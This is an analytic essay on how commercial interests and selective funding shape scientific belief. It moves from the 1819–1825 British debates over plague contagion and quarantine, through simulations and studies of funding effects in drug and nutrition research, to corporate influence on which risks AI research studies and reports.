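Sir John Jackson, a member of Parliament and a director of the East India Company, moved for a committee on plague in February 1819. According to Hansard, the printed record of parliamentary debates, Frederick Robinson of the Board of Trade supported him, saying that the arguments against contagion had struck him and that proving them would be of the highest importance to commerce. The College of Physicians had already told the government that the old doctrine of contagion was sound. Jackson chaired the committee, Robinson joined it, and Maclean was both the first and the last witness. Commercial interests had as good a chance of getting a medical theory accepted here as anywhere in Britain.

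The committee concluded that plague was contagious. It heard nineteen medical men, and a journal quoted by Kelly counted only two who disagreed. *Contagion of Plague*, a journal note of 1831, reprints a passage in which the physician Augustus Granville, who had testified for contagion, also counted two. Hudson Gurney, who sat on the committee with Jackson, recalled in Hansard's *Quarantine Laws Bill* that their colleagues had rejected Jackson's draft report. Jackson refused to sign the one they adopted.

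Only two of the nineteen doctors who testified doubted contagion. If half of all doctors had doubted it and the committee had called witnesses at random, the chance of hearing so few doubters would have been about 1 in 2,700. The committee did not choose at random, and a panel with more doctors from India might have divided differently. But the chairman doubted contagion himself and had no reason to exclude others who did.

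Most of the doctors who testified believed plague was contagious, but their evidence was confused. Granville complained that some of the witnesses had never seen plague and spoke only from theory. Charles Larkin, in *On Contagion* (1825), found the doctors' evidence so "involved and contradictory" that it left the subject more obscure than before. John Smith, a member of Parliament and a friend of Maclean, pointed out that the contagionists agreed on little except contagion. According to Hansard, he cited one who thought Britain safe from plague for eight months of the year and another who doubted that plague had ever passed Cape Finisterre. Ackerknecht's argument depends on the evidence, so the number of contagionist witnesses does not refute him, but it does show that commercial pressure had not yet moved many doctors.

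In 1824 a committee on foreign trade took up quarantine again but avoided the medical dispute. Charles Grant, who introduced the resulting bill, explained in Hansard that the committee had assumed that plague was contagious and refused to hear evidence to the contrary. The committee asked only which restrictions Britain could safely drop on that assumption. Sir Gilbert Blane, an eminent naval physician and a firm contagionist, thought all the bill's provisions were safe.

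The resulting Act of 1825 reduced the penalties for breaking quarantine, which had included death, and moved the costs from shipowners to the public. Waiting times also fell. They depended on a ship's bill of health, a certificate showing whether there was disease at the port it had left. Lord Darnley, quoted in Hansard, said that ships with foul bills would wait 15 days instead of 40, and those with clean bills might enter at once instead of after 21 days.

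Merchants thus got much of what they wanted from a Parliament that still officially believed in contagion. Some medical journals even accused Maclean of delaying the reform by tying it to a theory that most doctors rejected. They may have been right, although Parliament might not have looked at quarantine so soon without his campaigning.

Commercial interests also conflicted with one another. When a rumour spread that Britain was about to abandon quarantine, Marseilles, Genoa and Naples began to hold British ships longer than those of other nations. According to Hansard, George Canning, the foreign secretary, asked the doubters in the Commons to keep their opinions "a little more to themselves". William Huskisson, by then president of the Board of Trade, warned that British commerce would suffer if other countries thought Britain careless. Caldwell had complained in 1807 that admitting contagion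 hurt trade, but British ships were now suffering because Britain seemed to deny it. A merchant importing Egyptian cotton might want Parliament to reject contagion, while one exporting cloth to Marseilles had good reason to want it affirmed publicly.

### The uses of contagionism

Sir Thomas Maitland, the British governor of Malta and the Ionian Islands, found the doctrine of contagion politically useful. He reached Malta during the plague of 1813 and took charge of Corfu during another outbreak early in 1816. In both places he put soldiers on the cordons and gave civilian health officials little say. In *A System Only to Be Defended on the Principle of Positive and Ascertained Necessity*, Zarokostas argues that these measures also helped to establish colonial rule. The Ionian Islands were nominally an independent state under British protection. Maitland wrote to London that the plague showed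 the "inability of the Ionian Republic to carry on itself", while he and the colonial secretary were working out how to keep real power in British hands.

In 1819 the colonial secretary asked Maitland for information that would serve the Board of Trade's purposes. Maitland replied that plague spread only by contact and that isolation was the only way to stop it. The government circulated his letter widely, and the committee of 1824 used it as evidence. In Zarokostas's view, the Board considered contagion the politically safer doctrine. Robinson's speech of February 1819 is hard to reconcile with that view, unless the Board changed its mind after hearing from the College and from Maitland.

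Maitland's power grew with each epidemic, but that is not evidence that he was wrong. Isolation and warmer weather probably helped end the Corfu outbreak in March 1816. Maitland also applied the doctrine flexibly. He hoped a diplomat might quietly persuade Naples to lift its quarantine on Malta, which had been free of plague for fifteen months, and he broke the quarantine rules himself more than once.

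The College of Physicians also had a stake in the theory of contagion. It had recommended the quarantine laws, and Maclean was telling Parliament that any educated person could judge the question as well as a physician. Blane feared that the quarrel exposed the "dignity of the profession" to outsiders' sneers.

### Did anticontagionism ever prevail in Britain?

Williams called anticontagionism the establishment view in Britain, but this was not true of the 1820s. In October 1825 *Medical Jurisprudence*, an item in a medical journal, repeated the claim that Maclean had made "very few converts among his professional brethren". Smith, however, told the Commons that a great many doctors had changed their minds since 1819. Both sources were partisan, and nobody had surveyed the profession. Newspapers were friendlier to anticontagionism than doctors were. *The Times* thought that recent inquiry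 had greatly shaken the old doctrine of contagion, though it also urged caution.

The law changed slowly after 1825. In 1844, according to Hansard's *Quarantine Laws and Regulations*, a speaker in the Commons was still complaining that the captain of a ship from the Mediterranean had to answer questions requiring, by his count, 123 replies. Anticontagionism was officially endorsed only in 1849, when the Board of Health, on which Chadwick sat, reported that contagion as people had understood it until then did not exist. A reader promptly wrote to The Spectator to dispute the report.

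Parliament had therefore relaxed quarantine twenty-four years before a British government body rejected the theory behind quarantine. If the new theory had produced the new policy, we would expect the opposite order. Spain fits Ackerknecht's argument better. In the 1820s, by Kelly's account, Maclean persuaded the Cortes, the parliament restored by the liberal revolution, to overturn the country's sanitary laws. Anticontagionism eventually became influential in British public health, but mainly through the sanitary movement of the 1840s, whose leaders were more interested in drains and sewers than in shipping.

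### Six tests of an interest explanation

These disputes suggest six questions to ask when someone claims that an interest explains a belief.

1. Did the belief precede the interest? If it did, the interest cannot have created the belief, though it may have helped to spread it, as happened with Maclean. To answer the question we need dated statements from before and after the person's situation changed. We also need to consider interests other than money, because someone without a patron may still want fame or a post.

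2. Do people with the same interest disagree? Hayes made his living by shipping goods from Smyrna, even during epidemics, and still told Parliament that goods carried plague. Lord Belgrave told the Commons about a merchant connected with the Levant Company who expected to gain £4,000 or £5,000 from the bill of 1825 and called the money "the price of blood". Belgrave did not name him and was himself a contagionist, so the story deserves little weight. A few exceptions would not refute a general tendency anyway. To measure one, we would have to compare how many merchants doubted contagion with how many otherwise similar people did.

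3. Does the rival theory also serve someone? If both theories have beneficiaries, pointing to those on one side gives us no reason to prefer the other. Contagion helped Maitland and the College of Physicians, and quarantine reform helped importers. Cleaner water had its beneficiaries as well. Mantovani and Hamlin discuss industrialists who wanted towns to buy waterworks because their factories needed the water. They sometimes argued that it would improve public health, and it did.

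4. Did policy change without belief changing? When it does, as in 1825, interests may have worked on lawmakers directly, and we cannot treat the new policy as proof that anyone accepted a new theory. The reverse also happens. European governments came to agree on the cause of cholera and went on disagreeing about quarantine.

5. Was the evidence balanced? A count of experts cannot settle this, as the nineteen witnesses of 1819 showed. And even balanced evidence leaves as much room for training, temperament and personal experience as it does for interests. A doctor who had worked in Calcutta and one who had read Galen at Oxford could disagree about plague without either having a penny at stake.

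6. Could the cause run the other way? People often acquire interests because of what they already believe. Maclean's theory made him useful to the Levant Company, and he sought its patronage after his medical career had stalled. If Baldwin is right, even a state's political character may partly result from the epidemics it has fought. It helps to find out who approached whom, and whether the patron had other candidates to choose from.

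## How funding can tilt a science

The Levant Company backed Charles Maclean, who already denied that plague was contagious. Companies today can likewise support honest researchers whose methods or conclusions already suit the funder. This practice, called selective funding, can change what a whole field believes even if nobody distorts a result.

Philosophers of science have used computer simulations to work out how funding could tilt a science. Other researchers have looked for a funding effect, a measured difference between the results or conclusions of sponsored and unsponsored studies. Most of their evidence comes from medicine and nutrition, where someone can eventually check who was right.

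### Choosing the researchers

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts with a medical disaster. An irregular heartbeat, or arrhythmia, precedes most heart attacks, and in the 1970s cardiologists hoped that suppressing arrhythmias with drugs would prevent the attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that the drugs sometimes made arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged the drugs by how many patients died, which took years to measure. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle instead looked at whether the heartbeat became more regular, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

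Drug companies funded Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how American regulators should evaluate the drugs. Researchers with other views attended but did not get to speak. When Winkle noticed a potentially deadly side effect and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published prolifically and became influential. Heartbeat gradually became the usual measure of success, even among researchers without company funding. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

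When Morganroth was working with industry in 1986, he recommended much the same methods as he had in 1978. The companies had picked him for views he already held. Many industry-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Sceptics could still suspect that the money had influenced these researchers without their noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation in which this cannot happen. In it, 20 scientists must decide whether a drug is better than no treatment. Patients do well 50 per cent of the time without the drug and 45 per cent with it, but the scientists don't know this. The simulation repeats these steps.

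1. Each scientist tests whichever option he or she currently thinks is better, usually in 50 to 100 trials. The scientists share their results with their neighbours in a network, and everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
2. Scientists use different methods, so they record different success rates for the same treatment. The program draws each scientist's rates at random from around the true ones. One who looks at heartbeats might record that the drug works 50 per cent of the time.
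3. A company looks for scientists whose methods flatter the drug by more than a set margin, such as 3 percentage points, and pays for them to run extra trials.
4. Now and then a scientist leaves and a newcomer arrives. The newcomer copies the methods of someone already in the field, and is more likely to copy those who run more trials.

The last step lets the company's influence grow. If two scientists run 75 trials each, a newcomer is equally likely to copy either. If the company pays one of them to run another 100, the newcomer has a 70 per cent chance of copying that one. Scientists trained in the funded scientist's methods may then qualify for company money themselves.

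Holman and Bruner found that even modest funding made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and larger sums did more damage. When all the scientists used the same methods, the company had no effect, because it had nobody to choose between. Variety of methods is therefore what makes selective funding possible, although scientists usually think of it as healthy. (In the simulation, variety also led some communities astray without any company money.)

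Public money did not necessarily help. Holman and Bruner added to their model an agency that gave grants to every scientist who ran more than 75 trials. Suppose two scientists can each run 60 trials on their own, and a company pays for 20 more by the scientist whose methods it prefers. That scientist now also qualifies for a public grant, while the other gets nothing. Rewarding productivity this way made the community less accurate. When the agency ignored industry-funded trials, its grants made the community considerably more accurate.

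Nobody estimated these numbers from a real field, so the simulation shows that selective funding can mislead honest scientists but not how often it does. It also leaves out some ways fields correct themselves. Unlike Winkle, the simulated scientists never change their methods, and they cannot organise one large trial to settle the question.

### Choosing the results

A company can also choose which results to publicise, without influencing the scientists who produce them. American tobacco companies did this after studies in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer. In December 1953, the heads of six companies agreed on a joint response and set up a research committee. In 1954, the committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable research to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. The companies also funded their own research.

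*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) simulates both tactics. Scientists compare a familiar treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that is slightly better but, as far as they know, could be slightly worse. Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment, hear directly from some of the scientists, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Nobody invents data, hides a study or runs a bad one, but a propagandist who sees every study sends the policymakers only those in which the new treatment did badly.

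An example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the new treatment succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the rival hypothesis is that it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and each study has ten patients. Each success is 1.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60 per cent (0.6 ÷ 0.4), and each failure is 1.5 times as likely if it is 40 per cent. A study with *k* successes and 10 − *k* failures therefore multiplies the odds on the truth by

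1.5^*k* ÷ 1.5^(10 − *k*) = 1.5^(2*k* − 10).

Six successes multiply the odds by 2.25, and four divide them by 2.25. About 17 per cent of honest studies will show four or fewer successes through bad luck alone, so if scientists run 36 studies, about six will come out this way.

Suppose a reader starts at even odds and hears directly of three studies with six successes each. The odds that the treatment works rise to about 11 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. A lobbyist then sends the reader six studies with four successes each, and each one divides the odds by 2.25. The reader now thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the treatment works, even though every study was real and the reader's arithmetic was correct. Someone who had read all 36 studies would be almost certain that it worked.

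The trick depends on small studies and small effects. If each study had 100 patients instead of ten, fewer than 2 per cent of the studies would show the treatment failing more often than it succeeded, so the lobbyist would have few to send. Policymakers are also harder to fool if they listen to more of the scientists. But adding scientists to the field often makes them easier to fool if they still hear from the same number, because the lobbyist has more studies to choose from.

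A long scientific debate can also help the lobbyist. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in earlier simulations that scientists often do better when they share results slowly, because they don't all follow the same early fluke. Weatherall and colleagues found that this delay can hurt the public, because policymakers keep receiving a biased selection of results while the scientists are still undecided. In some of their simulations, policymakers became nearly certain of the false theory while the scientists agreed on the true one.

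A propagandist who runs studies and publishes only the convenient ones does best to make each study as small as possible. With enough money for 1,000 patients, they would run 1,000 studies of one patient each. In this example, the treatment would fail in about 400 of the studies, and publishing only those would make it look as if nobody had ever got better. No journal would accept such studies, but for the same reason, many weak studies serve the propagandist better than a few strong ones. Passing on other people's results is still often cheaper and more effective, particularly in a large field with a hard question.

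Weatherall and colleagues also replaced the propagandist with a journalist who tries to be fair by reporting one study from each side. Policymakers still learned the truth, but more slowly. In the example, one study from each side typically multiplies the odds on the truth by about 1.5, while two studies picked at random multiply them by about 5. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to give controversial subjects balanced coverage, and the tobacco industry used the rule to get its research on the air.

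Real policymakers are less gullible than the simulated ones, who don't consider why someone is sending them studies. If the reader in the example knew that scientists had run 36 studies, the lobbyist's six would be reassuring, because a treatment that succeeded only 40 per cent of the time should have produced about 23 like them. The reader therefore needs to know the total number of studies, which is hard to find out when companies can leave their failures unpublished.

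### What happens in drug trials

Medicine has the most evidence on funding effects. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), so if 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

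The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often, which suggests that some of the bias came in when researchers interpreted the results.

Company-sponsored trials might get better results even if everyone involved is honest, because companies know their drugs well and may pay for trials of only the promising ones. The Cochrane reviewers could not fully rule out this explanation because they were comparing trials of different products.

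*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors. Wyeth alone funded fourteen trials comparing its antidepressant Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug's advantage over the weakest treatment in its trial was 49 per cent larger, on average, when its maker was involved.

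The objection was partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs, and they also chose weaker drugs to compare them with. Oostrom's method removes both influences, but a large effect remained. The trials were also similar in dose, length and type of patient, though they may have differed in ways nobody recorded.

Most of the difference came from which trials the companies published. When Oostrom added unpublished trials, the effect shrank considerably. Weatherall and colleagues simulated this tactic, in which the propagandist runs honest studies and shares only some of them. Selective publication may also help explain why the standard checks in the Cochrane review revealed so little, because nobody can tell from a published trial how many others its sponsor kept back.

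In 2005 the leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, which makes a missing result easier to notice. The sponsorship effect was smaller afterwards, and smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones. Other rules and attitudes changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause.

### Reviewers who read the same evidence

Literature reviews offer another way to answer the objection that companies back better products. People who review the same question judge much the same evidence, so if their conclusions vary with their funding, product quality can't be the reason.

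*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) examined 17 systematic reviews of whether sugary drinks cause weight gain. Two researchers who did not know who had funded each review classified its conclusions. There were 18 conclusions in all, because one review reached different conclusions for adults and children. Five of the six conclusions from authors with a declared tie to the food industry were that there was too little evidence of a link, compared with two of the other twelve. Conclusions from authors with industry ties were thus five times as likely to report too little evidence, but with so few reviews the confidence interval for that ratio runs from 1.3 to 19.

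Of the six reviews with ties to sponsors, only one found a link. It had declared a connection to the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, while the other five had ties to soft-drink or sugar interests. A sponsor interested in water has no obvious reason to defend sugary drinks, so this exception may fit the pattern after all.

The independent reviewers may have been the biased ones. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that academics have prejudices and careers to advance, and that journals might prefer independent papers that report harm. They answer that the best later trials in children supported the link between sugary drinks and weight gain. Without such evidence from outside the reviews, the difference between the two groups would not have shown which was wrong.

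Sweetener companies and their competitors have both funded reviews of artificial sweeteners. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) reports that three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results on weight, compared with only one of the 23 reviews without industry sponsorship. All four reviews that received money from competitors reached unfavourable conclusions. A reader therefore could not correct for industry funding simply by trusting the reviews that were less favourable to sweeteners.

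In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero asked why reviews of passive smoking disagreed. Researchers with tobacco funding were less likely to find a link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. Later evidence supports the link, though the size of the risk is still uncertain.

Studies do not always find a funding effect. Probst, Grummich and colleagues (2014), in *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, counted eleven earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found an association with positive results and six did not. The effect ran the other way in an analysis of animal research on statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, titled *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored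 Studies*. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials may want accurate animal results rather than exaggerated ones, while an academic may need a striking result to get published.

### Real research on a convenient subject

Funders can also influence which questions scientists ask. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes research that is accurate and often very good but still misleads people about something important. Northeastern University, where Freeborn works, gives the example of Coca-Cola, which funded research on the benefits of exercise for health and weight. Those benefits are real, but people who hear mostly about exercise may worry less about sugar.

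The tobacco companies' research committee similarly supported Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute, whose work, as Weatherall and colleagues stress, convincingly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The companies could then point to asbestos whenever someone blamed cigarettes. Checking Hueper's results for bias would not reveal the problem, which was how other people used them.

Some researchers suspect that social media companies have done the same by funding studies of their users instead of their products. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It checked whether any author had worked for, received funding from, or collaborated with staff at Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the three to five years that the journals' disclosure rules cover.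 It found such a tie in 49 per cent of the papers, but a tie was apparent from the paper itself in only 20 per cent.

A small group of authors had most of the ties. Only 21 per cent of the 1,210 authors had any, and a tenth of the authors received 79 per cent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration with each company. Almost all of those who had published six or more of the papers had ties. This fits Holman and Bruner's account, if companies pick a few researchers who then become prominent. But companies might equally seek out people who are already prominent, and we cannot tell from the data which came first.

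Bak-Coleman and colleagues also estimate that about four in five of the papers had an author, editor or reviewer with a tie to industry. This figure is less certain because most reviewers are anonymous, and the team assumed that they resemble the 82 who let the journals print their names.

Industry ties were unusually common in papers about people sharing misinformation, many of them experiments with false headlines. They were rare in papers about how the platforms themselves work, where the companies might have more to fear from the results. This pattern fits the suspicion that industry ties draw research attention away from the platforms. It could also mean that companies favored researchers who were already studying headlines, or that outsiders studied headlines because platforms rarely let them see how their algorithms work. The study did not compare what tied and independent papers concluded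 about the same question, so it does not measure a funding effect as Oostrom's does.

A company's researchers can also make findings look better or worse through their choice of statistical methods. The 2025 paper by Bak-Coleman and colleagues describes a Meta study that used a lenient threshold for improvements in well-being, accepting results that chance alone would produce up to one time in ten. Meta and a group of academics later used a stricter method to study the 2020 American election. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent. That result would have passed the lenient test (p = 0.015), but it failed the stricter one, which corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.076). This correction is good practice, but it creates bias if a company asks for it only when the research might reveal a harm.

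### Funders with nothing to sell

Governments, universities and charities also choose whom to support. In Holman and Bruner's simulation, the company affects the outcome only by giving more resources to scientists whose methods lead to one answer. A foundation with a sincere conviction would have the same effect if it chose people the same way, as would a ministry that wanted to look tough or a professor who hired only former students.

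Some funders are more dangerous than others. One funder's preferences do less harm if others have different ones, and a funder that wants the truth can support people who disagree with it or pay for a decisive trial. A company that sells a harmful product has a much stronger reason to avoid both. We can compare funders by whom they turn down, whether they let researchers publish unwelcome results, and what they do when someone like Winkle changes his mind.

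### Without an agreed outcome

Selective funding could tilt research on AI risk in much the same way. Some researchers make abstract arguments about future systems, others test existing models, and others document cases of people harmed by automated decisions. A funder that prefers one of these methods can help the researchers who use it publish more and train more students, without asking anyone to change a conclusion.

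Selective sharing needs even less money. Language models respond differently from one attempt to the next, so someone who runs 1,000 tests can publish the ten most alarming answers without lying about any of them. A company can publish ten reassuring ones in the same way. As with the lobbyist's six studies, readers need to know how many tests the publisher ran and how it chose which to report.

Funding bias is much harder to measure in research on AI risk than in medicine or nutrition. Cardiologists could eventually count deaths, and nutrition researchers could run trials with children, but nobody can rerun history with advanced AI and count how often it ends in a loss of control. If company-funded papers on AI risk were more optimistic than independent ones, the difference would not show which group was closer to the truth. And because an AI company may benefit from either alarm or reassurance,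 anyone looking for a funding effect would have to state which conclusion the funder prefers before seeing the results.

The same difficulty affects claims of distraction. We can call the asbestos research a distraction because we know how many lung cancers smoking causes. When advocates of the present-harms theory say that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, they assume they know which danger is greater. They could still look for evidence of whether funding moved researchers from discrimination to extinction or brought in new people who would never have studied discrimination.

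Narrower questions about AI have answers that people can check, such as whether a safeguard stops a model from helping with an attack. A company and an independent group could test the same model, much as Oostrom compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. But the company controls the model and may change it or limit what outsiders can see. While academics were studying Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and the researchers did not disclose these measures when they published.

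## Company money and AI research

Technology companies employ many of the people who study AI risk and supply others with money, computing power and data. Publication records show which risks both groups study, but rarely why. A company that publishes little about a danger may fear what the research would reveal. It may also have nobody who knows the subject or no good way to measure the danger, or its researchers may believe that something else is more dangerous.

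### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (AI that produces text or images) from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). Most came from OpenAlex, an open research database. OpenAlex had nothing from Anthropic, so the team also gathered papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

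The team used o3-mini, an OpenAI language model, to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from their titles and abstracts and sort them into eight categories. The team divided credit for a joint paper among the institutions according to how many of its authors each had. Counted this way, the companies wrote fewer papers on generative AI than the universities (1,527 compared with 3,578), but their papers were cited more often (about 120,000 times compared with about 79,000).

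Safety was the subject of 16 per cent of companies' papers, compared with 12 per cent of universities' papers. The companies' safety research concentrated on testing models and on alignment, which here means training a model to behave as its makers intend. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies study their models in the laboratory and neglect what happens once people use them.

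The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), a summary by the same team, makes the stronger claim that 96 per cent of corporate "safety" outputs stop at concerns that arise before release, but the paper does not support that figure. The number comes from a separate keyword search for eight topics, such as medicine and misinformation, where the team thought deployed AI posed high risks. The search found 67 company papers, 4 per cent of everything the companies wrote about generative AI. The other 96 per cent includes hundreds of papers that had nothing to do with safety.

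The paper gives the share of papers on each topic that were also about safety, which allows a rough correction. If those shares were the same for companies and universities, about one in eight of the companies' safety papers dealt with one of the eight topics, compared with nearly one in five of the universities'. That gap is much smaller than the summary suggests.

The gap also depends heavily on the topic. The table gives Strauss and colleagues' counts, along with each group's count per 1,000 of its papers on generative AI.

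| Topic | University papers | Per 1,000 | Company papers | Per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 16 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

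Medicine and misinformation account for the whole difference. On the other six topics combined, companies published about 35 papers per 1,000 and universities about 32. Expertise may explain the gap in medicine, since three of the six universities have medical schools. It explains the gap in misinformation less well, because the companies can see how people use their models and the universities mostly cannot. For their size, companies published twice as much as universities on accuracy, and inaccurate models drive customers away. Commercial interest can evidently encourage research on a product's defects as well as discourage it.

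Copyright is a useful case because nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of infringement, and a company that published research on the problem might help the people suing it. Companies published two papers on copyright, but universities, which the lawsuits did not threaten, published only three.

These counts are crude. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnosis. The sample also leaves out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, in which they describe many of their safety tests. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to keep its methods from competitors, so published papers may be becoming a less reliable guide to what companies study.

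The AI Disclosures Project also has a stake in the result. It campaigns for companies to release more data about deployed AI, and three foundations fund its work. However, it has published its code and data, so anyone can redo the count.

### Profit or conviction

Strauss and colleagues offer two explanations for the companies' priorities. One is commercial interest, and the other is the belief that advanced AI could destroy humanity, which leads researchers to look for danger inside the model rather than in how businesses use it.

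Yudkowsky was writing about the control of superintelligent machines by 2002, long before anyone was selling chatbots, so profit did not create the loss-of-control theory. Similarly, the Levant Company did not create Charles Maclean's theory of plague. But profit may have affected which parts of the loss-of-control theory companies worked on. OpenAI's early research included studies of how to release language models and how people misused them. According to Strauss and colleagues, its research later moved towards existential risk and profitable applications.

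Alignment research serves both safety and commercial motives, so the two are hard to separate. Techniques meant to keep a model under control also make it follow customers' instructions, and they helped make OpenAI and Anthropic prominent. A researcher who fears extinction and a manager who wants a better product might approve the same project. The amount of alignment research a company does is therefore weak evidence of why it does it. Subjects on which the company changed its behaviour are better evidence.

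### Reports that lost their detail

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models. It scored each report on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A subject scored 0 if the report left it out and 3 if the report gave enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while independent evaluations averaged 2.64.

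That comparison is unfair to the developers. The team found independent papers by searching for each subject, so those papers were bound to cover it, while a developer lost points for every subject it skipped.

The trend over time is better evidence, because difficulty cannot explain why a company stops reporting something it has already managed to report. Models released in the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 for reporting environmental costs, and those released in the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. The earlier group had only four models, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines when they followed individual developers. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its OPT model and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

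Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers, and some described the motives directly. One said that bias is "something we downplay", given the political climate. Another said that companies keep quiet about the environment because they don't want to look bad. The first interviewee also said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". However, interviewees complained that good measures did not exist for privacy and the treatment of data workers, and Reuel and colleagues accept that this partly explains the gaps in those areas.

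Ten anonymous interviews are a small sample, and the decline was uneven, with average scores for bias rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third. Still, this is the clearest evidence that commercial and political interests have affected how companies treat part of the present-harms theory. On bias, those interests seem to have been as much political as commercial, which is consistent with a company wanting to avoid a quarrel with the government.

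### Harms that almost nobody studies

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers have overlooked two harms of relying too much on chatbots. One is deskilling, in which people lose abilities because a machine exercises them instead, and the other is addiction. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the documents that seven American and Chinese developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech had been a main concern from the beginning, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction hardly came up. (Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias had declined, but they scored detail, and a company can go on mentioning a subject while disclosing less about it.)

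A search of the titles and abstracts of papers at leading technical conferences found that, out of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety and only 10 dealt with threats to thinking or mental health. It found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, though they admit the list relies heavily on their own perception. Companies must obey laws against discrimination and illegal content. They want products that people trust and feel comfortable using. Toxic text is easier to recognise than a slow loss of skill, and easier to publish on quickly. University researchers also tend to follow the industry, which has the money, the models and much of the talent.

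The commercial explanation is strongest for addiction, since a company that sells access to a chatbot may lose money by persuading people to use it less. But researchers with no chatbot to sell ignored the subject too. Chalkidis and Søgaard attribute this to the industry's capture of academic research. They may be right, but if every agreement between companies and universities counts as evidence of capture, the claim can't be disproved. Their search also covered technical conferences, but psychologists and doctors publish elsewhere. *Brainrot* itself reviews studies of both harms.

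Lack of time and money is another explanation. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, and interviewed 17. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more research on people than they were doing. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the largest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Preferring not to do such research scored 1.3.

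Research on people can cost far more than research that uses only computers. One researcher interviewed lost a grant and had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people's brains respond when they work with AI. Another estimated that a computer-only paper cost less than $1,000. Some students also had supervisors who opposed research on people, and one student planned to "shoehorn in" topics they cared about while making the work look like ordinary AI research.

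High costs could explain why universities neglect research on deskilling and addiction, even if companies put no pressure on them. Cost is a poor explanation for why companies neglect it too, because they could easily afford a $300,000 study and already have users who could take part.

### Money for other people's research

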